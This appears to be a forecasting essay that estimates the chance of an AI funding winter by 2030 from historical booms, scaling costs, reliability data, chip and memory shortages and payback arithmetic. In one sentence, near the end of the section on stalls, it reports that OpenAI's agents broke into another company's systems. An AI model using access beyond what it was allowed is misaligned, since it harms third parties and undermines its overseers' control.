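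The telecoms bust counts, but only just. Spending was 52% below its peak in 2003 and 51% below in 2004, and the fall was somewhat larger after adjusting for inflation. This supports the objection that the dot-com crash would have qualified as a winter. Spending recovered extremely slowly. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts it at $89.6 billion in 2024. The report's average for 2020–24 implies about $102 billion in 2022, the highest since 2001 but still below the 2000 record. USTelecom is a trade association that lobbies for its members, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate a slump from two decades ago.

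American railroads probably also belong on the list, although the evidence is less precise. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, writes that railroad spending reached nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, with bonds supplying more than three-quarters of the money. Jay Cooke was financing a second transcontinental line when his bank failed in September 1873. Within two years, a third of railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and construction of new lines had halted. Ahamed thinks the crash set the network back half a decade. Two smaller booms followed, and both ended in busts.

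Three of these four booms ended in something that would count as a winter. The true base rate must be lower, because historians write about the spectacular failures. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* cites an academic study of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000, 14 of which had no bubble. Wang and Chen's list of technology booms includes cloud computing, which needed vast data centres and later produced durable profits. It seems fair to guess that about half of booms on this scale end in a winter.

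The 2030 deadline lowers the estimate further. In all three series, spending took three years to fall from its peak to less than half that level. If AI spending fell at the same pace, it would have to peak by 2027 for a winter to begin by the end of 2030. It might fall faster, because companies can cancel chip orders more quickly than a railway can abandon a half-built line. If we guess that half of such booms end in a long bust, and that half of those busts would start by the deadline, the chance is 25%.

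AI spending might also recover sooner because chips need replacing sooner than optical fibre. A company with too much fibre can go many years without buying more, but chips become outdated within a few years. A company that bought too many would then have to start buying again if it still wanted to offer AI services, perhaps soon enough to end the slump within two years. The Economist estimates that the assets of an average American technology firm last nine years, against 15 for telecoms assets in the 1990s. It treats the shorter lifespan as a danger, since a crash would leave behind less of lasting use.

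### Funding that moves from one AI theme to another

AI's own recent history looks more reassuring. *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and now understand bubbles differently") is a study by the research account Dongcha Beating, carried by the Chinese business site Huxiu on December 3, 2026. It draws on 1,742 funding rounds and valuations. Its analysts grouped the companies by theme, such as self-driving cars or computer vision, and added up the funding for each year in 2025 dollars.

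Funding for individual themes often collapsed. Companies selling AI and automation software to businesses raised $5.1 billion in 2021, then averaged less than $700 million a year over the next two years, a fall of 86%. Funding for computer vision fell 67% in the two years after its 2020 peak, and funding for medical AI fell 75% after 2021. Of the 84 yearly theme totals that the analysts could compare with the previous year's, 14 had fallen by more than half. If that rate of one in six held, a theme would have about a 52% chance of at least one such year in any four.

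Total private investment in AI was much steadier. It was $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which the analysts used. It fell 28% from 2021 to 2023, and no more than 22% in any single year since 2013. Money that left one theme usually went to another. Developers of the most advanced models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $294 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. Some themes also recovered. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021, $1.7 billion in 2023 and $18.7 billion by November 2026. These figures fit Joshi's description of AI as a series of rolling bubbles.

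The totals appear sound. Wang and Chen quote an AI Index figure of $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025, which matches the 83% American share that Huxiu gives. The figures for individual themes are less reliable, because the analysts picked companies that had been prominent in each theme. A few very large funding rounds can therefore double or halve a theme's total from one year to the next.

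The larger problem is that the series begins in 2013, after the last winter had ended. Twelve yearly changes without a halving are consistent with an annual chance of a halving as high as about 20%. The study treats the late 1980s as a real winter, when money and people left the field together, and reports that attendance at the AAAI's annual conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. The AI Index also counts mainly private investment in companies. It leaves out much Chinese state funding and most hyperscaler spending on data centres, which is the spending that would have to halve in a winter.

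Investors may also find it harder now to move money between themes. In 2021 AI took 35% of American venture capital, and investors who lost confidence in business software could turn to chips or self-driving cars. By 2026 AI's share was 83%, concentrated in models, computing power and applications. These depend on one another, so if customers stopped paying for models, chipmakers and data-centre builders would suffer too. The companies are also selling a lot of shares, which was one of the things that tended to come before a crash in Greenwood and colleagues' data. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19.

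### A starting range

Usable estimates of the probability that an AI winter starts by the end of 2030 range from about 6%, if AI has had only one winter, to about 25%, based on the railway and telecoms busts. AI's past winters are the same kind of event, but there have been only one or two, and they depended on government officials who no longer control most of the money. The infrastructure booms probably deserve somewhat more weight because private investors paid for them and they were similar in size relative to the economy. Ahamed puts current AI spending at 2–3% of GDP, and American railroad construction averaged about 2.5% in the 1870s and 1880s.

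Greenwood and colleagues have the best data, but we can't turn their result into a probability of a winter without knowing how often a crash leads to a lasting cut in investment. It works better as a check, and the 13% and 27% worked out above are at least compatible with the other figures. Total AI funding has been steady since 2013, which is a reason to lower the estimate, but only slightly because the record is so short.

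Weighting the base rates this way suggests a starting probability of about 15–20%. Grunewald estimated 5% and one of his readers proposed 30% or more, but neither required the fall to last two years.

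## Checking whether AI progress could stall

The starting range of 15–20% is based mostly on other booms and does not reflect how well AI technology is doing. If progress stalled, funding could fall in stages. Each further gain would cost more than the last, so developers would have to spend more or settle for smaller gains. Buyers would have less reason to pay for a new model barely better than the old one. Investors would then lower their estimates of future income, and some data centres would no longer look worth building.

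This sequence can break at any stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives passenger aircraft as a precedent for a stall in AI, since they got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Airlines kept buying aircraft for decades after that, because a new plane could be cheaper to run without being any faster. Similarly, AI models could stop getting better at hard tasks while companies were still finding uses for them.

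Usefulness can also stall while capability keeps rising. DEC's expert systems did their job, but most other buyers couldn't maintain theirs. When an Anthropic model set a record for working alone in May 2026, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please! expressed doubt that the record would by itself persuade companies to hand work over (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). A stall in usefulness threatens funding more than a stall in capability does, but it is harder to measure.

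### Why equal gains need multiplied computing

Developers train a language model by having it predict pieces of text and adjusting it after each error. More computing allows a larger model and more text, and the error falls roughly according to a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the prediction error, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Some versions add a constant for error that no amount of computing can remove.

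Suppose b is 0.05. Cutting the error by 10% then takes (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or about 8.2, times as much computing. If the first model cost $500 million to train and the price of computing stayed the same, a model with 10% less error would cost about $4.1 billion. The next two 10% cuts would require models costing about $34 billion and $280 billion.

Customers pay for useful abilities, though, and these are only loosely linked to lower prediction error. Bengio and colleagues mention that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A small gain in prediction might therefore have great commercial value or almost none.

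### The cost of training runs

In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for a leading training run cost about $500 million, and they expected the next generation to cost $1–10 billion. Computing for the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. They warned that companies might cut this spending sharply if it failed to produce revenue, which would limit progress.

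Training computing can't keep growing fivefold a year for long without becoming unaffordable. Four more years of that growth would multiply it by 625 and raise the cost of a $500 million training run to about $312 billion. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the run would cost about $78 billion. Alphabet expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in all of 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). Bengio and colleagues also cite forecasts that training computing could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits on energy, chips or data, but at the recent pace it would grow that much in only three years.

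If growth in computing stopped, progress would depend more heavily on better algorithms, which have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Under a power law, the two sources of progress add on a logarithmic scale. Fivefold growth in computing contributes ln 5, or 1.6, and algorithms contribute between ln 2, or 0.7, and ln 6, or 1.8. Without more computing, progress would continue at roughly 30–50% of its earlier pace. The figure could well be lower, because researchers also need computing to test new algorithms.

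A funding cut would slow AI progress, and slower progress would give investors another reason to cut. A forecaster who adds the chance of a technical stall to the chance of a financial crash will therefore count some winters twice.

One expensive failure doesn't seem to be enough to start a decline in AI investment. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and planned to release it in June, but then abandoned it. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* (roughly, "Gemini 4 is heading to users, but inside Google it is raising doubts and unease") cites an analyst's estimate that training such a model can cost up to $400 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, still raised its planned capital expenditure for the year in July. By October, Google had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon.

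### The supply of good training data

Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so four more years at that rate would require about 39 times as much data. People don't produce good new text nearly that fast. Early language models could draw on decades of existing digital writing. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts this backlog among the advantages behind the boom, some of which will eventually run out.

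Developers can have models write more training material, but Kebande (2026) warns in *The End of AI Exponentiation* that models trained on AI output may get worse from one generation to the next. A model tends to reproduce common patterns and miss rare ones, so rare patterns can become rarer with each generation. The paper is an overview and has no new measurements of how serious the problem is.

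The danger is smaller when something other than the model can check the output. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, or put a proof through a proof checker, and then train on the attempts that passed. This probably helps explain why models have improved so quickly in programming and mathematics. A legal strategy or a plan for reorganising a company is much harder to check. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether the new reasoning methods work as well outside mathematics and programming. If they don't, progress could stall for many customers while continuing for programmers.

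During an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for limits that could stall AI progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or better algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. The investigators weren't confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they learned more. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

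### Unreliability on long or unfamiliar tasks

METR also produces the most widely quoted measure of how long a task AI can handle. It estimates how long software tasks take skilled people, has models attempt them, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-4 managed about four minutes in 2023. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the best result by February 2026 was 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, or two working days, that spring.

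A model that fails half the time is no use for many jobs. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the measure doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI, and that nobody has results for 95% or 99% success. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model could do tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success, but only 27 minutes with 80%.

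A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long a task AI can complete at higher success rates. If the chance of success halves with every additional 16 hours of human work in the task, Mythos Preview should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, not far from the 4 hours that METR measured. At 99% success, the limit would be about 14 minutes. The calculation is crude, and it would have overestimated Opus 4.5's result at 80% more than threefold.

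Results from everyday work are much worse than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from the companies' own research and found 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks, since an expert in the relevant area can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses for comparison. But Naam finds a gap of more than thirtyfold between benchmark projections and real work, and thinks it is growing.

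The same company data show rapid improvement. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers giving the agents easier tasks.

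Whether a buyer can tolerate these failure rates depends on how easy failures are to spot. If a program takes 16 hours to write and 20 minutes to test, a tool that gets it right half the time is valuable, but it is much less valuable if a person has to repeat most of the work to find the mistake. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take substantial human effort to correct. Unreliability is therefore a good reason to expect uneven and perhaps disappointing sales, but the 2026 figures show no sign that reliability has stopped improving.

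### Dependence on new algorithms

More computing power can't explain all the recent progress. GPT-5 was probably trained with less of it than GPT-4.5 and still did better on many tests. Developers also found that models gave better answers when they could work through a problem at length before answering. Discoveries like these are harder to forecast than chip production, and they can stop coming. Antibiotic research produced many breakthroughs from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed once researchers had made the easier discoveries.

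AI might help by producing new ideas itself. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then let six AI models try, with up to $10,000 for each run. The two best made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and beyond about $3,300 even the best model was less cost-effective than human labour. The test was hard because the contestants had already found most of the easy improvements. Developers have since released stronger models.

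Faster coding doesn't speed up research in proportion either. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project could go no more than five times faster. OpenAI has named computing and tasks that resist automation as possible limits on progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

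### The progress of 2026

None of these limits stopped progress in 2026. The best score on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September 2026, leaving little room for the test to measure further improvement. Experts had earlier given AI only a 50% chance of reaching 75% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030.

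AI also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof, released by OpenAI on October 6, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Such results earn little money directly, but they are strong evidence that models had not yet reached their limits.

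OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined projects under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This is consistent with Naam's much shorter times, because a system can complete some long projects without being reliable on most short ones.

It is less clear whether progress is speeding up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to a summary on the Russian site iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) (roughly, "Google claims self-improving AI, but its own report sees no acceleration"), the company's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, against 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in speed was not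 statistically significant. About 88% of code changes still needed human work. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic in late November and credited the recent leap in its models to AI helping to build AI.

OpenAI's figures also suggest steady or slightly faster progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a Capabilities Index and estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to another iXBT article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra models.

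The case that AI progress is accelerating rests mainly on Anthropic's models. METR estimated that they had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the current speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI could be largely improving itself within a year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was also partly catching up with its rivals, and Naam cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

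This disagreement matters less than it might seem for forecasting an AI winter, because the developers' figures all show steady or faster progress. However, the figures come from the developers' own data and mostly cover well-defined tasks.

### How likely a stall is and what would show it early

The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues on four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It considered all four plausible. In the stall scenario, AI gains run into fundamental limits after 2025. The year 2026 went very differently, so a stall would now have to begin later.

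A stall in AI progress would have little time to cause a winter by the end of 2030. If AI spending fell at the pace of the railway and telecoms busts, it would have to peak by 2027, and METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent progress before about October of that year. A stall in 2028 could still cause a winter by the end of 2030, but only if spending fell much faster than it did in those busts.

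A reasonable guess is that capability has a 10% chance of stalling by the end of 2028 and staying stalled for two years. If one such stall in three led to a winter by 2030, this route would account for about 3 of the 15–20 percentage points in the starting range. A gradual slowdown is much more likely than a complete stall, mainly because training costs can't keep multiplying, but companies could adjust to it more easily. A stall in usefulness is also more likely, and it will probably show up in customers' spending before it shows up in test scores.

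These measures could give early warning of a stall. The thresholds are judgements.

| Measure | Latest reading | Possible sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in Epoch's index | About 14 points | Less than 7 points in a year, across several developers |
| OpenAI agents' success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 35% in October 2026 | No rise in two successive reports |
| Task length at 80% success in real research | 9 minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI | No growth while benchmark scores keep rising |
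| Computing used in the largest training runs | Growing about fivefold a year | Much slower growth when chips are available |

Several cancelled flagship models within a few months would also be a bad sign, especially if the developers had used far more computing power than before. One cancellation, like Google's, is weak evidence.

False alarms are likely because a few months without a better model can have several causes that could look much the same from outside. Scores on an old test flatten when models have solved nearly everything in it, so forecasters need new and harder tests to tell whether progress has stalled. A shortage of chips can delay new models even when the methods still work. Developers also keep some of their strongest models private, and OpenAI paused part of its training work in 2026 to improve security after its agents broke into another company's systems.

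## Checking the supply of chips, memory and electricity

AI companies sometimes spend less than they planned because they can't get the chips, memory or power they want. Weak demand also lowers spending in the current quarter, but it leaves equipment idle, prices fall and companies cancel projects. In a shortage, existing equipment runs at nearly full capacity, prices rise, and buyers spend the money later.

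A shortage can also limit overbuilding. Suppose companies want to install 200 units of computing in a year, but suppliers can deliver only 140. If customers need only 120, the excess is 20 units instead of 80, and the companies still have the money they would have spent on the other 60.

High prices make a winter harder to measure, though, because spending would fall when a shortage ended, just as it would if chips got cheaper. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported in August that memory costs had risen by more than 300% in a year. If memory used to account for $10 of every $100 a company spent on servers, and its price quadrupled, the same servers would now cost $130. If memory prices then returned to normal, spending on those servers would fall by 23%.

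### TSMC's caution

The chip manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, mostly in Taiwan, which is at risk of war. For years it expanded slowly. *AI in 2026* (2025), an outlook from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, cites the analyst Ben Thompson on the "TSMC Brake", noting that TSMC's revenue had grown 50% since 2022 while its capital expenditure had grown only 10%.

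TSMC needs more than five years to develop a new generation of chips and bring it to mass production, so it has to commit money long before it knows what demand will be. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said he believed each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If four rivals each expect to win half of the same market, together they will order twice as many chips as that market needs. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

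The brake is weaker now. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, up from the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Chips are still scarce, though. Wei said TSMC's capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

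Two pieces of TSMC news from October could mislead a forecaster. Wei said the company was being "prudent" about 2027, but Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) (roughly, "TSMC posts record profit on AI") connects the remark with expensive components and weak consumer markets. TSMC also left its capital budget unchanged while raising its sales forecast, but meeting that budget still required a steep increase in spending. It had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach even the bottom of its budget range, it would have to spend 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third.

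### Memory until 2028

The memory shortage began in late 2025. IDC (2025) attributed it partly to manufacturers moving production from phone and PC memory to more profitable memory for AI data centres. By December 2026, long-term contracts and AI orders took up about half of the available capacity, according to IDC estimates in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and even then new factories will serve AI and other servers first.

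Phone makers are short of memory because AI companies can pay more for it. IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. Memory makers therefore probably have some protection if AI orders fall, since phone makers would buy part of the spare output, though at lower prices.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end have moved later. MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* (2026) reports that in February IDC expected no easing until at least mid-2027, so the earliest date moved back by about a year in ten months. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, also thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028. Acer's chairman disagrees, and accuses the big suppliers of using public shortage forecasts to signal covertly to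 one another on prices (Duprey, *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing*, 2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Team Group sells memory and Acer buys it for its computers.

Prices are better evidence that memory is scarce today. In the second quarter of 2026, average prices rose 47% for DRAM, the working memory in a computer, and 63% for NAND, which stores files. These increases are weak evidence about 2028, however, because high profits encourage every manufacturer to build more capacity. Wei said he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%.

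### Electricity and unfinished buildings

The International Energy Agency projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, according to Wang and Chen. That is about 14% growth a year. The extra 465 terawatt-hours would require an average of 53 gigawatts, roughly the full output of 53 large nuclear reactors.

A world total can hide local shortages. Each data centre needs a grid connection, backup generators and cooling by a certain date, and a single missing item can keep thousands of chips switched off. Local votes against data centres also cause delays. In December 2025, Sequoia Capital predicted that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays", because makers of generators and cooling equipment had not expanded fast enough and skilled workers were scarce.

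That forecast has held up well. Between 30% and 50% of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 could slip to 2027 or later, according to *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (roughly, "Microsoft's neocloud partners face delays in building AI data centres"), a 2026 ServerNews summary of a Business Insider report. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-year, builders had started work on only half the sites due to open by December. An AI data centre takes about two years to build, so the other half had almost no chance of opening on time.

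### Microsoft's $45.2 billion quarter

Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026. The company had planned about $50 billion, and analysts had expected $50.7 billion. Shares in neoclouds, young companies that rent out AI computing, fell overnight, with CoreWeave losing 5.8% and Nebius 6.3%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*.

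Late deliveries can lower Microsoft's reported spending for a quarter, which could be mistaken for a cut in its AI plans. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the finance chief, Amy Hood, said outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease on the day the lease starts, so if a supplier finishes a building in October instead of September, the whole amount moves into the next quarter.

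Other figures support Hood's explanation. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%, and the company forecast growth of 49–50% for the next quarter, with demand still above supply. It expected to spend more than $50 billion in that quarter and to speed up spending further in the first half of 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) shows that, among the other large buyers, Amazon and Alphabet kept their 2026 spending forecasts and Meta raised the bottom of its range, while Microsoft lowered its own forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion.

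Microsoft didn't name the late suppliers, but the research firm Aterio thinks they may include IREN and Nebius. ServerNews reports that a satellite image from October 21 showed one of IREN's Texas sites without backup generators or cooling. At a New Jersey site meant for Nebius, permits were hard to get, first for the generators and then for the fuel cells that were to replace them.

Microsoft's new commercial bookings, however, fell 12%. The company attributed the fall to unusually large Azure deals a year earlier, and its backlog of signed contracts was still up 73%, at $677 billion. One quarter's bookings are a poor guide to demand when they depend on a few huge deals, but several weak quarters in a row would be harder to explain this way.

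Mistaking a calendar year for a fiscal year can make a forecast increase look like a cut. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) (roughly, "Microsoft capex misses expectations, but not because it is pulling back from AI; CoreWeave and Nebius plunge after hours") correctly reported the delay but gave the $170 billion as the forecast for the fiscal year ending in June 2027, when it was for calendar 2026. On UDN's dates, Microsoft would have about $75 billion left for the first half of 2027, or $37 billion a quarter. That would be a cut of about 25%, but Microsoft had forecast an increase.

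### How a shortage can still cause a downturn

Investors who sold the neoclouds' shares had reason to worry even if Microsoft's demand was strong. A company that borrows $2 billion at 10% to build a data centre owes $100 million in interest for every six months of delay, with no rent coming in to pay it. The customer may also lose patience. Microsoft reduced its agreement with another neocloud, Nscale, in October because of delays in getting power.

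Over-ordering is a slower and probably larger danger. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppliers can't easily tell these extra orders from real demand, so they build factories to fill them. In the example below, customers need 100 units a year but order 150, and work they can't do in the first year is lost.

| Year | Needed | Ordered | Suppliers' capacity | Delivered | Left in stock |
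|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 0 |

Orders fall by two-thirds in the third year, although customers need as many units as before. Growth in their needs would make the fall smaller but wouldn't easily prevent it. If customers needed 130 units in the third year, they would use the 50 in stock and order 80, which is still 47% less than the year before. Their needs would have to double to keep orders at 150.

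If all AI spending followed this pattern, it would be below half its peak for only one year, so over-ordering alone would not cause a winter by the two-year definition. The risk is much greater if demand also weakens. Suppose customers' needs fall to 70 units in the third year and stay there. They order 20 units that year and 70 the next. Both are less than half the peak of 150, so a 30% fall in demand, combined with the earlier over-ordering, causes a winter.

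Suppliers suspect that this is happening. La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026) (roughly, "An order bubble in RAM?"), citing Nikkei Asia, reported in February that the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix were asking customers who the final user was and how much they really needed. Ferra.ru's *Samsung и SK Hynix предупредили о глобальном дефиците чипов памяти* (2026) (roughly, "Samsung and SK Hynix warn of a global memory chip shortage") reported that in the spring Samsung was filling a record-low share of its orders, and that customers who feared a shortage were already booking output for 2027. Neither report shows how large the excess is.

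Long contracts make orders harder to cancel. IDC says in ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026) that some cloud companies have secured memory through 2030 and 2031. PC Gamer's *Many consumer electronics manufacturers 'will go bankrupt or exit product lines'* (2026) cites a second-hand report that memory makers were demanding three years' payment in advance. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, though the total also covers energy and other supplies. Commitments like these could keep spending high for a while after demand fell. Buyers would then be paying for equipment they didn't need, leaving them less money for new orders once the contracts ended.

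La Opinión describes the memory market's usual cycle, in which hoarding drives up prices and then cancellations and surplus stock lead to sharp cutbacks. In the telecoms bust, the network equipment maker Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of surplus inventory in 2001, after a period of shortages in which customers ordered more than they needed. Yearly totals for telecoms investment don't show how much of the slump came from inflated orders and how much from weak demand.

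The PC market offers a smaller example from 2026. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences sold to PC makers fell 27% in the September quarter, while IDC expects PC shipments to fall about 14% over the year. The gap was partly due to PC makers and dealers using up stock. Microsoft also attributed the fall in its revenue to weaker demand and a comparison with a strong quarter in 2025, when support for Windows 10 was ending.

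An over-ordering bust can't start until supply catches up with demand. If IDC is right about memory, supply is more likely to catch up in 2028 or later than in 2027. The shortage makes an early winter less likely, but one could still begin by the end of 2030, especially if chip and memory makers open their new factories at the same time.

### Telling a delay from a fall in demand

Companies have an obvious reason to describe weak demand as a supply problem, so a forecaster should check the explanation against several figures.

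| Figure | Supply delay | Fall in demand | Microsoft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending forecast | Money moves to a later quarter | Later quarters fall too | $5 billion less in 2026, faster growth in early 2027 |
| Cloud revenue | Grows as fast as capacity allows | Slows even as new capacity opens | Up 48% |
| Signed contracts | Backlog grows | Customers cancel or don't renew | Backlog up 73%, bookings down 12% |
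| Price of computing | Holds or rises | Falls faster than costs | Revenue per token (a small unit of text) higher than expected |

The spending forecast is the easiest to check later. If Microsoft hasn't spent the missing $5 billion by the middle of 2027, it will seem much less likely that the spending was only delayed. A second postponement wouldn't prove that demand is weak, since power connections can take longer than promised, but if computing prices were falling at the same time, that would be strong evidence of weak demand.

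Chips in storage are harder to interpret. Sequoia Capital expected them to reveal construction delays, because a company that has chips but no finished building has to store them. But companies that have ordered too many chips will also have full warehouses. Orders placed after the buildings open can distinguish the two causes. Companies that were only delayed will install the stored chips and keep ordering, while those that over-ordered will install them and cut their next orders.

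## Checking whether revenue can pay for the spending

A shortage of chips shows that companies want more computing at today's prices, but a company can sell all of a data centre's capacity and still not earn back the cost of the equipment. A forecaster can work backwards from the spending to estimate how much revenue would be enough.

### The payback calculation

This example assumes $730 billion of capital expenditure in one year, slightly less than the $780 billion that the consultancy Bain expects five hyperscalers to spend in 2026, according to ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself*. It assumes that 75% of the $730 billion buys equipment that lasts five years and 25% buys buildings that last twenty. It also assumes that investors want a 10% yearly return and that half of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff.

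The equipment costs $547.5 billion and loses a fifth of its value each year, or $109.5 billion. The buildings lose $9.1 billion a year, and the investors' return is $73 billion. The revenue needed is therefore:

(109.5 + 9.1 + 73) ÷ 0.5 = $383 billion a year

This revenue has to come on top of what the companies would have earned without the new equipment. If the equipment lasts only three years, the figure rises to $529 billion. This method slightly overstates the revenue needed because it requires the full return every year, even after much of the equipment has worn out. Treating the outlay like a loan with equal yearly payments lowers the two figures to about $330 billion and $480 billion.

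To see which assumption matters most, halve each one in turn and leave the others alone.

| Assumption halved | Change | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $383 billion |
| Share of revenue left after running costs | 50% to 25% | $767 billion |
| Life of equipment | 5 years to 2.5 | $602 billion |
| Life of buildings | 20 years to 10 | $402 billion |
| Investors' return | 10% to 5% | $310 billion |

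The share of revenue left after running costs matters most, followed by how long the equipment lasts. People also argue most about these two numbers.

Bain's $730 billion total includes the hyperscalers' non-AI spending, such as on ordinary servers, warehouses and delivery equipment. ITPro also reports IDC's estimate of $497 billion for AI infrastructure in 2026, while Gartner's estimate, which covers a wider range of equipment, is more than $1 trillion. If two-thirds of the $730 billion is for AI, that part needs about $255 billion of extra revenue a year.

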